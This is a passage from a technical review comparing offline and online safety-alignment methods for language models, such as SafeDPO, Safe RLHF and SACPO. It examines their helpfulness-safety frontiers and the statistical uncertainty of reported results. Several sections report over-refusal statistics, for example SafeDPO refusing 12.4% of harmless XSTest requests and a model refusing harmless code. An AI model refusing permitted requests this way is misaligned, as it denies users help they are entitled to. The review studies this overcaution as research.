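A model's place on the frontier can depend on a tiny difference. Helpfulness DPO with Δ = 0 is there only because it scores 0.02 points higher for helpfulness than the version with Δ = 2, which is about five percentage points safer. That lead is meaningless because the scores aren't precise enough. Kim and colleagues report two sets of scores for what appears to be the same SafeDPO model, 4.61 and 96.9% in one comparison and 4.86 and 97.24% in another. The two helpfulness scores for harmlessness DPO with Δ = 0 are about half a point apart.

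The harmless ratios are uncertain too. With about 800 test responses per model, the 95% margin of error is 3.5 percentage points near a ratio of 50% and 1.1 points near 97%. The 10.5-point difference between helpfulness DPO and filtered DPO at Δ = 10 is well outside the noise from sampling prompts, and so is SafeDPO's 3.4-point lead over harmlessness DPO, also at Δ = 10. The 1.6-point difference between filtered DPO with Δ = 5 and with Δ = 10 is too small to establish which is safer.

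In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) determine which models are on the frontier at a chosen confidence level. They use pairwise judgements of which model did better on one quality. A model's score for that quality is its average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Their algorithm collects judgements in rounds, removes each model once it is clear whether it is on the frontier, and then collects further judgements only on the others.

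A model is easier to rule out when another model clearly beats it. Each rival that is ahead on every quality has a smallest lead, and the gap is the largest of these smallest leads. The number of judgements needed to rule the model out grows roughly with 1/gap², so a gap of one percentage point takes about 100 times as many judgements as a gap of ten points.

Shan and colleagues also use a stricter definition of dominance, in which one model must beat another on every quality. The usual definition allows ties on some qualities. In the rerun, MoCAN with λ = 2.0 and λ = 0.1 both have a helpfulness of 5.97, so the safer model dominates under the usual definition but not the strict one. Under the strict definition, there is no need to decide whether two scores are exactly equal, which is impossible to tell from noisy data.

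For a fixed set of test responses, a bootstrap is a simpler check:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original prompts, allowing repeats.
2. Recompute both scores for every model on that set.
3. Find the frontier.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and count how often each model is on it.

All the models must use the same redrawn prompts. A hard set of prompts then affects all of them, which makes the differences between models clearer.

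Neither approach accounts for randomness in training. A run with a different random seed gives a different model, so a claim about a method requires several runs at each setting. If results are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean with three runs, and about 1.2 with five.

Lee and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over five seeds, so readers can compare the gaps between methods with the variation between seeds. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO has a hypervolume of 10.590 ± 0.221, while the best baseline, Bone Soups, has 9.475 ± 0.107. That gap is much larger than the variation between seeds. On a summarization task, the corresponding results are 1.478 ± 0.111 and 1.470 ± 0.026. Lee and colleagues also count this as a win, but it is a tie because the difference of 0.008 is smaller than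 either standard deviation.

The symbol ± can also describe the spread of scores across test prompts. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way, reporting an average judge score of 7.49 ± 2.53 for its method, PLC, and 7.03 ± 2.75 for the next-best method for balancing objectives. These spreads mostly show that some responses were much better than others. The uncertainty of the average is the spread divided by the square root of the number of prompts. For 1,000 prompts it would be about 0.08, which doesn't account for differences between training runs.

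### Selection and unequal tuning

Choosing the best setting after looking at test results makes a method look better than it is. Suppose five settings each produce a model whose true ratio of safe responses is 50%. With 800 independent test responses per model, the highest of the five measured ratios will average about 52%. Choosing the setting on separate validation prompts and then testing only the chosen model removes this bias.

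Lee and colleagues tuned two reimplemented baselines in this way. They tried three learning rates for each, and other settings for one, then chose among the results using a validation set separate from the test set. They also left out a step of Bone Soups because its released code tunes that step on data that overlaps with the training set. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the baseline isn't the full published method.

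Unequal tuning can affect a comparison more than noise does. In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues gave SafeDPO a margin (Δ) of 10 and the DPO baselines no margin, and harmlessness DPO was 20 percentage points less safe than SafeDPO. With the same margin, harmlessness DPO is only 3.4 points less safe and its helpfulness rises from 1.04 to 3.43, though SafeDPO still dominates it. The appendix describes the safety gains from adding the margin to the DPO baselines as modest, but for harmlessness DPO it removes more than four fifths of the safety gap.

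Methods also differ in how much compute each point on the curve takes. Lee and colleagues draw each two-objective curve from 11 weightings. MAESTRO covers all 11 with one training run of 8.95 GPU hours, while training a separate model for each takes 101.94 GPU hours in total. They describe the separately trained models as an ideal benchmark and plot them, but leave them out of the hypervolume results. This may be because repeating the 11 runs for five seeds would take about 510 GPU hours.

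The four papers that report hypervolume differ on almost every choice:

| Paper | Points per method | Reference point | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 11 | worst scores among all methods, minus 10% of the range | standard deviation over five seeds |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 | not in the main text | none in the main text |
| Tan and colleagues | 6 | not in the main text | spread across test prompts, for average scores |
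| *APEX* | 1 | base model | none, single runs |

Tan and colleagues also report the maximum spread, which measures how far apart the ends of a curve are, and the inverted generational distance, which is the average distance from a reference frontier to the nearest measured points. The inverted generational distance requires a good reference frontier, and nobody knows the ideal one for a language model. A large spread isn't always good, since a poor model at one end can increase it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard way to test how well responses match a chosen set of weights. *APEX* describes reporting single runs as standard practice.

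### A protocol for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of two training methods could follow these steps:

1. **Use the same starting point.** Both methods begin from the same SFT model and use the same prompts and preference data. If one method needs extra labels or scoring models, the paper reports what they cost.
2. **Fix the budget in advance.** Each method gets the same number of settings, seeds and tuning runs. Six settings with three seeds each make 18 runs. At the 15 GPU hours per run that Huang and colleagues needed for MoCAN, that is 270 hours. PPO-Lagrangian, at their estimate of 40 to 60 hours per run, would complete only four to six runs in that time. A comparison with equal runs and one with equal computing time can therefore give different answers, and a thorough paper would report both.
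3. **Choose settings on validation prompts.** This includes the learning rate, β, the margin and the checkpoint at which training stops. The test prompts come into use only after all these choices are final.
4. **Compare helpfulness at matched measured safety.** The researchers name the safety levels beforehand, for example harmless ratios of 80%, 90% and 95%. If a method has no model at one of these levels, they add a run nearby or estimate the value from the models on either side. They don't extend a curve beyond its safest or least safe model.
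5. **Report the uncertainty of the difference.** An interval for the difference in helpfulness at each safety level should reflect both the choice of test prompts and the variation between seeds. If it includes zero, the experiment hasn't shown which method is better at that level.
6. **Publish every point.** A table should list the setting, seed, both scores and the measured KL for each model, including the dominated ones. If the paper also reports hypervolume, it should give the reference point and use the same number of points for each method.

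## Do offline methods dominate PPO-Lagrangian?

None of the head-to-head comparisons shows an offline method beating PPO-Lagrangian across a range of safety levels. The strongest result is for SafeDPO, which beat a newly trained Safe RLHF model on both helpfulness and harmlessness according to the unified evaluators. But human raters found almost no difference between the two, and SafeDPO refused more harmless requests. The other comparisons use Beaver checkpoints that Dai and colleagues had already released, so at best they show that an offline model can beat those checkpoints.

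| Offline method | PPO-Lagrangian opponent | Models: offline / online | Judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | released Beaver-v1 | 2 / 1 | v1 reward and cost models | different parts of the curve |
| SACPO | released Beaver-v1, v2 and v3 | 4 per sweep / 3 | GPT-4 | dominance reported over the checkpoints |
| MoCAN, PeCAN | released Beaver-v1 | sweep / 1 | GPT-4-turbo | ranking of methods not testable |
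| Primal-dual DPO | released Beaver checkpoint | sweep / 1 | reward and cost models | ranking of methods not testable |
| SafeDPO | new run | 1 / 1 | unified models | dominance for one pair of models |
| SafeDPO | new run | 1 / 1 | people | no measurable difference |
| SafeDPO | new run | 1 / 1 | GPT-5.1, on harmless and unsafe prompts | neither dominates |

### C-DPO against Beaver-v1

In the opening table, which Liu and colleagues based on BeaverTails prompts, neither C-DPO model dominates Beaver-v1. The λ = 1 model came closer, scoring 2.51 points higher than Beaver-v1 on reward but also 2.17 points higher on cost. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because their standard errors are only about 0.2 for reward and 0.4 for cost, even if each prompt's five responses count as a single observation.

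All three models could lie on the same frontier, with Beaver-v1 nearest the safe end. Moving from Beaver-v1 to C-DPO with λ = 1 gains 1.16 points of reward per point of added cost, while moving from there to λ = 0.4 gains only 0.15. The ideal frontier has the same shape, steep at the safe end and flatter as cost rises. C-DPO and PPO-Lagrangian may therefore have equally good curves.

The models' different starting points could also explain some of the reward gap, especially since Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the whole BeaverTails dataset before running C-DPO on 15,000 of its entries.

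Another problem is that the reward and cost models that scored the results had also labeled C-DPO's training data. Liu and colleagues consider this fair because Safe RLHF used the same pair of models. But PPO can exploit the models' errors more easily than a method that only chooses between two recorded responses.

Beaver-v1 may also be a poor stand-in for PPO-Lagrangian in general. In this test it had the lowest reward of all five models, 5.77 points below the DPO model trained for helpfulness. But Kim and colleagues' own Safe RLHF run, scored with what appears to be the same reward model, came out far above a DPO model trained for helpfulness. The prompts and starting models differed, so the results needn't match, but the two PPO-Lagrangian models ended up at opposite ends of the helpfulness axis, so a comparison with only one of them is weak evidence about the method.

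### SACPO against three Beaver models

SACPO's comparison is better controlled. Wachi and colleagues started from the same Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF and trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF preferences. They say their training conditions matched Beaver-v1's and were less favorable than those of Beaver-v2 and v3, which had more and better data. GPT-4 judged the outputs and was not used to train any of the models compared.

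The SACPO paper reports that its models were both more helpful and more harmless than the Safe RLHF models, which amounts to a claim of dominance. This result is more convincing than C-DPO's because the SACPO and Safe RLHF models were trained from the same starting model.

The main weakness is the small number of prompts. If we treat two models' results as independent, their win rates have to differ by about 11 or 12 points before sampling noise becomes an unlikely explanation. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces this margin by an amount that depends on how often the models succeed and fail on the same ones.

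The choice of prompts also matters. Dai and colleagues had used the same red-team prompts to measure both helpfulness and harmlessness. Wachi and colleagues switched to harmless requests for helpfulness because, in early experiments, GPT-4 had rated Beaver-v2 and a safety-trained DPO model as more helpful than the researchers themselves did. This correction is sensible, but it means the result applies to ordinary requests, where an overcautious model loses points, and may not hold for helpfulness scores on dangerous prompts.

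The three Beaver models come from successive rounds of training rather than a sweep, so the comparison can't rank the methods.

### MoCAN, PeCAN and primal-dual DPO

Huang and colleagues also started from Alpaca-7B. They conclude that MoCAN gave the safest model at every level of helpfulness. If so, Beaver-v1 is less safe than the point on MoCAN's curve with the same helpfulness. But that point may lie between two trained models, so there may be no trained MoCAN model that dominates Beaver-v1.

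The MoCAN paper also gives a theoretical reason why PPO-Lagrangian may perform poorly. The correct update to λ depends on the average cost of the best policy for the current λ, but Safe RLHF takes only a small training step before updating λ again. The cost is therefore measured on a policy that has not finished adapting, and λ may move by the wrong amount. This could explain why Beaver-v1 falls short of the curve. The paper does not test this explanation, which would require training PPO-Lagrangian for longer at each λ or starting it from the λ that MoCAN computes.

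Du and colleagues also compare primal-dual DPO with a released Beaver checkpoint. The two middle models in their primal-dual DPO threshold sweep fall well below the line between the outer ones, so whether the method looks better or worse than Beaver may depend on which of its models we pick. This uneven sweep can't make up for the lack of a Beaver sweep.

### SafeDPO against a new Safe RLHF run

Kim and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian themselves instead of using a released checkpoint. Both methods started from the same SFT model. For Safe RLHF, they used the official code and the original paper's settings, but set the batch size to 8 to avoid running out of memory.

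In the main comparison, SafeDPO dominates this Safe RLHF model under the unified evaluators, whichever safety metric is used, although its lead in helpfulness is only 0.38 points.

The lead in safety is much larger than the noise from sampling prompts. Since both models answered the same 798 prompts, we can compare them prompt by prompt:

| | Safe RLHF safe | Safe RLHF unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO safe | 701 | 72 |
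| SafeDPO unsafe | 9 | 16 |

Which model is safer overall depends only on the 81 prompts where exactly one of them gave a safe response. SafeDPO was the safe one on 72 of these and Safe RLHF on 9. If each model were equally likely to be the safe one, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of less than one in a billion. SafeDPO's harmless ratio is 7.9 percentage points higher than Safe RLHF's, with a 95% interval of about 5.8 to 10.0. When GPT-4 judged the same responses, only SafeDPO was safe on 27 prompts, and there were no prompts where only Safe RLHF was safe.

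These counts compare two trained models, so they don't show how much the result would change with new training runs. For that, Kim and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and scored the models with the unified evaluators:

| Method | Helpfulness (standard error) | Average cost (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | 4.38 (0.11) | −6.23 (0.13) |
| Safe RLHF | 3.25 (0.54) | −2.66 (0.63) |

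They conclude that SafeDPO consistently achieves higher reward and lower cost. The evidence for lower cost is reasonably good. The difference is 3.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 6.1 if results vary roughly normally between seeds. The helpfulness difference is 1.1 points, but its interval is about −1.1 to 3.3, so three seeds aren't enough to establish which method is more helpful.

The Safe RLHF model in the main comparison was about one point better than the three-seed average on both axes, so the comparison didn't rely on an unusually bad run. But a single run is a poor guide to Safe RLHF, because the method's standard errors are about five times SafeDPO's.

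The small batch may have contributed to this variation. With fewer responses per update, PPO's estimate of how to change the model is noisier, and so is the average cost used to update λ. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu, Gao and colleagues identify large batches as one of the main factors in good PPO performance. Kim and colleagues don't report a run with a larger batch, so we can't tell how much of SafeDPO's lead would remain with one.

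We also don't know how Safe RLHF would do at SafeDPO's level of safety. A stricter cost threshold should produce a safer model. If helpfulness falls as safety rises, as it usually does, SafeDPO would keep its advantage at the very safe end. At harmless ratios of 80% or 90%, though, a tuned Safe RLHF model might be the better choice. SafeDPO's margin Δ doesn't change its ideal solution, so the method has no setting designed to reach those levels.

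### What people and other judges found

In the human evaluation, the five raters called 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. SafeDPO therefore dominates on the raw percentages.

These differences are well within sampling error. With 200 responses per model, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points for safety and 10 for helpfulness. If each person labeled every response, there were 1,000 labels per model, and SafeDPO's lead amounts to 11 labels for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Even if the labels were independent, the margins would be about 2 and 4 points, still larger than the leads. The labels aren't independent, because five people labeled the same response and the model answered each question twice.

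Despite the tie in the human test, either model could be several points ahead on helpfulness. On safety, the human results suggest a smaller gap than the one measured with the unified cost model, although SafeDPO could still be 5 points ahead.

SafeDPO's advantage is clearer when general chat models judge the responses. GPT-5.1 judged it more harmless than Safe RLHF in 57.9% of direct comparisons and less harmless in 36.4%. GPT-4 compared each model with the SFT model under three sets of instructions, and SafeDPO had the higher win rate for both helpfulness and harmlessness under all three. Its lead in harmlessness ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points. The helpfulness results are weaker evidence because these judges tend to count safety as part of helpfulness.

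XSTest gives a different picture of helpfulness, because 250 of its 450 prompts are harmless requests. Many of them sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game. The other 200 prompts are unsafe. GPT-5.1 judged the responses:

| Model | Harmless requests refused, fully or partly | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
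| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |

SafeDPO refused 31 harmless requests and Safe RLHF refused 8. On the unsafe prompts, SafeDPO gave no harmful responses and Safe RLHF gave 31. Both differences are too large to attribute to the choice of prompts, so there is a trade-off and neither model dominates. The PKU-SafeRLHF test set can't show this trade-off because most of its prompts invite harmful responses. Kim and colleagues suggest that SafeDPO's hard constraint makes it more conservative when a harmless prompt resembles a dangerous one.

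Safe RLHF also had a better trade-off than SafeDPO in the LARA experiments. The Beaver scoring models used there may favor PPO-Lagrangian, but the result shows that which method ranks higher can depend on the base model and the evaluator.

### The 2024 methods against the same new run

Kim and colleagues also used the unified evaluators to score the released SACPO and P-SACPO checkpoints and their own MoCAN and PeCAN models. None of these models had the extra fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K that the new Safe RLHF run received.

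| Model | Helpfulness | Mean harmlessness | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, main run | 4.23 | 3.63 | 88.97% |
| SACPO | 2.80 | 4.34 | 89.60% |
| P-SACPO | 3.88 | 4.16 | 85.46% |
| PeCAN, λ = 3.2 | 0.61 | 4.33 | 90.63% |
| PeCAN, λ = 0.15 | 5.35 | −0.38 | 48.38% |
| MoCAN, λ = 2.0 | 5.97 | −0.24 | 49.75% |

None of these offline models dominates the Safe RLHF run. SACPO and the stricter PeCAN model are slightly safer but less helpful, while MoCAN and the looser PeCAN model are more helpful but much less safe. Safe RLHF dominates P-SACPO if the safety axis shows the harmless ratio, but not if it shows mean harmlessness.

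Whether P-SACPO dominates Safe RLHF also depends on which Safe RLHF run we use. Over three seeds, Safe RLHF averages 3.25 for helpfulness and 2.66 for mean harmlessness. P-SACPO beats both averages but does not dominate the run in the table.

On XSTest, SACPO narrowly dominates Safe RLHF. It refused two fewer harmless requests and gave three more harmless responses to unsafe prompts. Differences this small could easily come from the choice of prompts. This new test, which used a different Safe RLHF model, therefore neither clearly confirms nor clearly refutes the original claim that SACPO dominates the Beaver models.

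### The case for online training

Online training gives a model feedback on its own current responses. Suppose a model learns during training to stop giving direct instructions for a crime, but starts presenting the same instructions as a fictional story. If the stored comparisons contain no such stories, an offline method can't correct this. PPO will sample some of these stories, and the cost model can penalize them if it scores them as harmful.

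The three Beaver rounds added new human judgments and red-team prompts between training runs so that later training could target the remaining weaknesses. Harmful responses fell sharply over those rounds, which is good evidence for collecting new data but doesn't show that PPO was necessary.

A team could collect the same judgments between rounds of DPO, but the offline methods in these comparisons learned from a fixed dataset. Most of their papers compared them with a first-round Beaver model. Only Wachi and colleagues report a comparison with the final Beaver model, which went through all three rounds.

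Outside constrained alignment, several studies have compared online and offline training more directly. Xu and colleagues tested PPO and DPO on tasks ranging from dialogue to programming and found that a well-tuned PPO could beat DPO on all of them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller advantage for PPO, up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Better preference data made a larger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%.

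*Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline training at matched KL divergence from the starting model, so neither can score higher simply by moving further from that model. Online training still performed better, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could fully explain the gap. Models trained offline were better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good responses.

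The advantage seems to come more from fresh samples than from reinforcement learning. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen, Lan and colleagues ran DPO on newly sampled responses, drawn either from the current model or from a copy updated only occasionally. Both versions performed about as well as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method, and all three clearly beat offline training. The experiments covered mathematics and instruction following.

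These results suggest that an online version of C-DPO or SACPO might improve on the offline one without PPO. C-DPO already samples new responses in every iteration to update λ, and it could train on them too. But none of the general studies imposes a limit on harm, so they don't show whether fresh samples improve the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

PPO-Lagrangian is also no longer the only online method for the constrained problem. RePO, HC-RLHF and the optimistic primal-dual method are all reported to improve on earlier approaches, so an offline method that beats the 2023 version of PPO-Lagrangian hasn't necessarily beaten online training.

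### The case for offline training

The clearest advantage of offline training is its speed. On machines with 16 A100 graphics cards, Kim and colleagues trained a SafeDPO model in 1,388 seconds, or about 23 minutes. Safe RLHF took about 25 times as long, with 32,957 seconds for the language model and 2,243 for the reward and cost models, or nearly 10 hours in total.

This saves money and also makes it easier to draw a curve. Twenty-five runs are enough to test eight settings with three seeds each, which would give a curve with some estimate of its uncertainty, whereas one PPO-Lagrangian run gives a single point with no such estimate. A method with a slightly worse ideal frontier could still produce the better model within a fixed budget, because its users can try more settings.

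Offline methods also have fewer parts that can go wrong. SafeDPO adds one setting to ordinary DPO, the margin Δ, while users of Safe RLHF must choose the cost threshold, the initial λ, the learning rate for λ, and several settings for PPO and the scoring models. SafeDPO also uses a safe or unsafe label for each response instead of harmlessness preferences.

The three-seed experiment supports the claim that offline training is more stable, although the small PPO batch may exaggerate the difference. Offline training can still fail. Kim and colleagues found that raising Δ to 50 made SafeDPO less helpful, probably because the loss then pushes so hard against unsafe responses that it damages the model's writing in general. In the SACPO experiments, using KTO for the safety stage produced models barely more harmless than the SFT model.

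The MODPO paper comes closest to a fair comparison of whole curves, because Zhou and colleagues also swept the weights for their reinforcement learning baseline. MODPO's curves were at least as good, which is better evidence for offline training than any comparison with a single Beaver checkpoint. But that baseline kept its weights fixed during each run, so the result doesn't cover PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts λ during training.

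A similar experiment with PPO-Lagrangian would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. At the speeds Kim and colleagues report, training Safe RLHF at five cost thresholds with three seeds each would take just under six days on one 16-card machine, compared with about six hours for fifteen runs of SafeDPO.

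## What the shape of a frontier says about the cost of safety

The cost of safety is the helpfulness lost between two stated safety levels on one frontier. ("Cost" here has its everyday meaning, not the harmfulness score c.) If h(s) is the helpfulness of the most helpful model whose safety is at least s, then

cost of safety from s₁ to s₂ = h(s₁) − h(s₂).

Dividing this by s₂ − s₁ gives the price, the average loss per unit of safety gained. The seven-model frontier from the appendix by Kim and colleagues gives these values:

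| Harmless ratio | Helpfulness | Cost of safety | Price per 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.6% → 49.5% | 10.00 → 9.60 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 49.5% → 62.13% | 9.60 → 8.82 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 62.13% → 97.24% | 8.82 → 4.86 | 3.96 | 1.13 |

Helpfulness falls by 5.14 points over the whole range, but more than three quarters of that drop occurs in the last row. A figure for the helpfulness lost to safety therefore means little without the two safety levels it compares.

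The measured loss of helpfulness between a less safe model and a safer one can differ from the loss on the ideal frontier, because poor training can lower either model's helpfulness. The measured loss is too large if the safer model is poorly trained and too small if the less safe one is.

### Reading the shape

Along a flat stretch of the curve, safety improves with almost no loss of helpfulness. This reading assumes that both axes can measure real changes. Average cost can fall just because safe responses become even safer, and helpfulness scores can't show a loss if the judge gives every model close to full marks. A flat stretch can also lie behind the frontier. In the rerun of MoCAN, raising λ from 0.9 to 2 increased the harmless ratio by 4.6 percentage points and reduced helpfulness by only 0.05. But both models lie well behind helpfulness DPO, so a better-trained model may lose more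 helpfulness for the same gain in safety.

A knee is a point where the helpfulness lost per unit of safety gained rises sharply, which makes it a tempting place to stop. Stretching an axis can make the knee look sharper, so it is better to compare this rate on either side. In the table above, the rate in the last row is 1.8 times the rate in the row before it, or 2.2 times if we measure safety by mean harmlessness instead. The location of this knee is uncertain because there are no models between 62% and 97%. The table would look the same if the rate stayed low up to 90% and then rose sharply.

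At a steep end of the frontier, a small gain in safety comes with a large loss of helpfulness, often because the model has started refusing requests in general. *SafeThink*, a method that steers a reasoning model while it writes, avoids pushing safety that far. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) argues that a response only has to pass a safety threshold, and that maximizing its safety score could make it overly conservative. A steep end can also appear because the safety metric is near its maximum. A model with a harmless ratio of 99% can gain only one more point, however much helpfulness it loses. Damage to the model's writing, as in SafeDPO with Δ = 50, can also cause a steep end. Counting refusals of harmless requests and reading some responses should separate these cases.

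A gap in a frontier often means that nobody trained a model in that range. In the PeCAN rerun, the harmless ratio rises from 48% to 88% between λ = 0.15 and λ = 1, while helpfulness drops from 5.35 to 0.85. More runs between those two values of λ might fill the gap.

A dent that contains trained models may mean that optimization failed, although a plot of raw reward can have dents even with perfect training. In one example of failed training, Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on a simple mixture of helpfulness and safety data, which can contain contradictory preferences. The resulting model learned to refuse without learning when to refuse. It refused to write a harmless piece of code but still produced harmful content for another prompt.

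On some stretches of a frontier, helpfulness and harmlessness improve together, so making a model safer seems to make it more helpful. Liu trained Llama-1-7B with DPO for harmlessness alone, and its average reward on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless prompts rose from 0.44 to 3.93 while its average cost, where lower is safer, fell from −7.60 to −12.43. This is probably because the SFT model was far behind the frontier. Gemma-2B started with a much higher reward, and the same kind of training lowered it from 8.55 to 7.81. Joint improvement can also be real, if harmful answers are also poor ones, or an artifact, if the judge counts safety as part of helpfulness.

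### The same two models on different prompts

How much helpfulness a model loses for safety also depends on the test prompts. Liu used five sets of prompts to score two Llama-1-7B models, one trained for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The table gives the change from the first model to the second.

| Test prompts | Reward lost | Reduction in average cost | Reward lost per point of cost |
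|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 1.17 | 0.29 | 4.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.82 | 0.31 | 2.6 |
| WizardLM | 1.05 | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| Vicuna | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | 2.38 | 4.57 | 0.5 |

The reward lost per unit of cost reduction is about eight times as high on Koala as on Anthropic's prompts, even though the models are the same. The first four ratios are imprecise because they divide by small differences in cost. Both models already had average costs of about −10 or lower on those four sets, so there was little harm left to remove, and the plot can show little besides lost reward there.

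Some of the "helpfulness" lost on harmful requests is unwanted help, and Kim and colleagues' human evaluation can be used to estimate how much. Raters judged helpfulness without regard to morality. They rated 43% of the SFT model's responses safe and 86.8% helpful, compared with 94.3% safe and 49.9% helpful for SafeDPO. Making the model safer therefore seems to have reduced helpfulness by 36.9 percentage points.

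But the share of responses that were both safe and helpful didn't fall. It was at most 43% for the SFT model, because only 43% of that model's responses were safe. For SafeDPO it was at least 44.2%, because 49.9% of its responses were helpful and only 5.7% were unsafe. The net loss in helpfulness was therefore entirely a loss of helpful but unsafe responses. With only 100 questions, the two shares could differ somewhat on other prompts, but these results don't suggest that SafeDPO lost much legitimate help on requests of this kind.

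### Over-refusal on XSTest

Refusing a harmless request is a real loss, and XSTest measures this directly. Kim and colleagues' full results cover seven models:

| Model | Harmless requests refused, fully or partly | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 0% (0 of 250) | 14.5% (29 of 200) |
| Filtered DPO | 0.4% (1) | 26.5% (53) |
| DPO for harmlessness | 4% (10) | 81.5% (163) |
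| Safe RLHF | 3.2% (8) | 84.5% (169) |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% (3) | 84.5% (169) |
| SACPO | 2.4% (6) | 86% (172) |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% (31) | 100% (200) |

These results have a clear knee at P-SACPO. Going from DPO for helpfulness to P-SACPO gives 140 more harmless responses to unsafe prompts and only 3 more refusals of harmless requests. Going from P-SACPO to SafeDPO gives 31 more harmless responses but 28 more refusals, almost one for each unsafe response removed.

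Kim and colleagues link SafeDPO's position to its hard constraint, which gives unsafe responses zero probability, however helpful they are. An average-cost limit can leave some probability on a slightly unsafe but very helpful response, because λ penalizes harm by only a finite amount.

The hard constraint alone can't explain why SafeDPO refuses harmless questions, though. A good answer to a harmless question is safe, so the ideal policy under that constraint would still give it. The refusals must come from a trained network that can't always distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. The constraint may make this worse, since training always ranks a safe response above an unsafe one, however unhelpful the safe response is.

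The evidence for this link is only suggestive, because each method has only one checkpoint. SafeDPO differs from Safe RLHF in its training algorithm and data as well as its constraint, and the SACPO models started from a different model. Safe RLHF with a stricter threshold might refuse just as many harmless requests. Testing several thresholds for Safe RLHF and several margins for SafeDPO on XSTest would show much more clearly what the hard constraint contributes.

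The choice between models also depends on how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose a service receives 100 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous. At the rates in the table, replacing P-SACPO with SafeDPO would prevent about 16 unsafe responses and add 112 refusals. With the numbers of requests reversed, the replacement would prevent 155 unsafe responses and add 11 refusals. These estimates don't apply to ordinary requests that don't sound dangerous, which both models would probably refuse less often.

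### Moving along a frontier and shifting it

Changing λ or the cost threshold moves a model along a frontier. Better data, a more capable base model or a different style of response can shift the frontier itself, so that a model is more helpful at the same level of safety. To show a shift, researchers have to use the same prompts and evaluators before and after the change.

A larger model doesn't always shift the frontier. Kim and colleagues applied SafeDPO to five base models, and all five had harmless ratios between 95.5% and 97.9% afterward. The 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 8B versions scored between 4.29 and 4.86 for helpfulness, with no upward trend, while the 13B version scored 7.60. The models come from different families, so the jump at 13B may not be due to size. The experiment has one checkpoint per size, so it gives only one point on each model's frontier.

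Adding harmless requests to the training data can greatly reduce unnecessary refusals with only a slight loss of safety. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their 7B model refused 47.67% of harmless test requests when trained without harmless requests and 22.33% when trained with them, while its safety score fell from 98.99 to 96.05. Randomly sending some requests to the original model instead would move results along a straight line back toward that model's scores. At the same loss of safety, this would have reduced refusals only to about 45%.

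Their training also rewards a different style of refusal. For each harmful prompt, one language model lists relevant safe advice, and another scores the response higher if it includes such advice. The model being trained can then earn credit for helping with the legitimate part of a request while withholding the rest. Their main ablation doesn't remove this reward on its own, so its contribution is unclear. Whether the new style counts as a shift also depends on whether the evaluator regards a safe redirection as helpful.

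### The "safety-helpfulness ceiling"

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) claim in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that most methods only trade safety against helpfulness along a fixed frontier. They attribute this to the training prompts. They argue that if a prompt asks only for something dangerous, no response can score well on both axes, however many the model samples.

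The test used 16, 32 and 64 sampled responses per prompt. On safety prompts, over 30% of responses received the lowest grade for helpfulness, and sampling more didn't improve the distribution of grades. This is unsurprising if the distribution covers all sampled responses, since more samples from an unchanged model should improve the best response without changing the share of responses at each grade.

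Running DPO on both objectives together, with pairs selected from these samples, gave helpfulness win rates of 54.41%, 53.04% and 54.33%, with harmless rates above 99% each time. Taking more samples no longer improved the results. But this limit applies to one way of selecting data, and other methods or weights might have done better with the same prompts.

Their own method, MORA, changes the prompts:

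1. Find safety prompts on which the model's responses have low helpfulness scores.
2. Have a language model combine each one with a complementary request, in several versions.
3. Sample responses to each version, and keep only versions that produce both acceptable and unacceptable responses.
4. Choose the version with the widest gap in score between its best acceptable response and its worst unacceptable one, and use those two responses as a training pair for DPO.

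A combined prompt contains something the model should help with and something it should refuse, so DPO can use it to teach the model to do both in one response. This isn't possible with a purely dangerous prompt.

When models were trained for both objectives at once, MORA had a harmless rate of 96.54% and a helpfulness win rate of 79.13%. It dominated all seven alternatives in the table, including MO-ODPO (95.00% and 69.06%) and MODPO (69.42% and 75.03%). In a separate experiment, adding up to 5,000 MORA pairs to a fixed set of safety data raised the helpfulness win rate to as much as 73%, while the harmless rate stayed above 97%.

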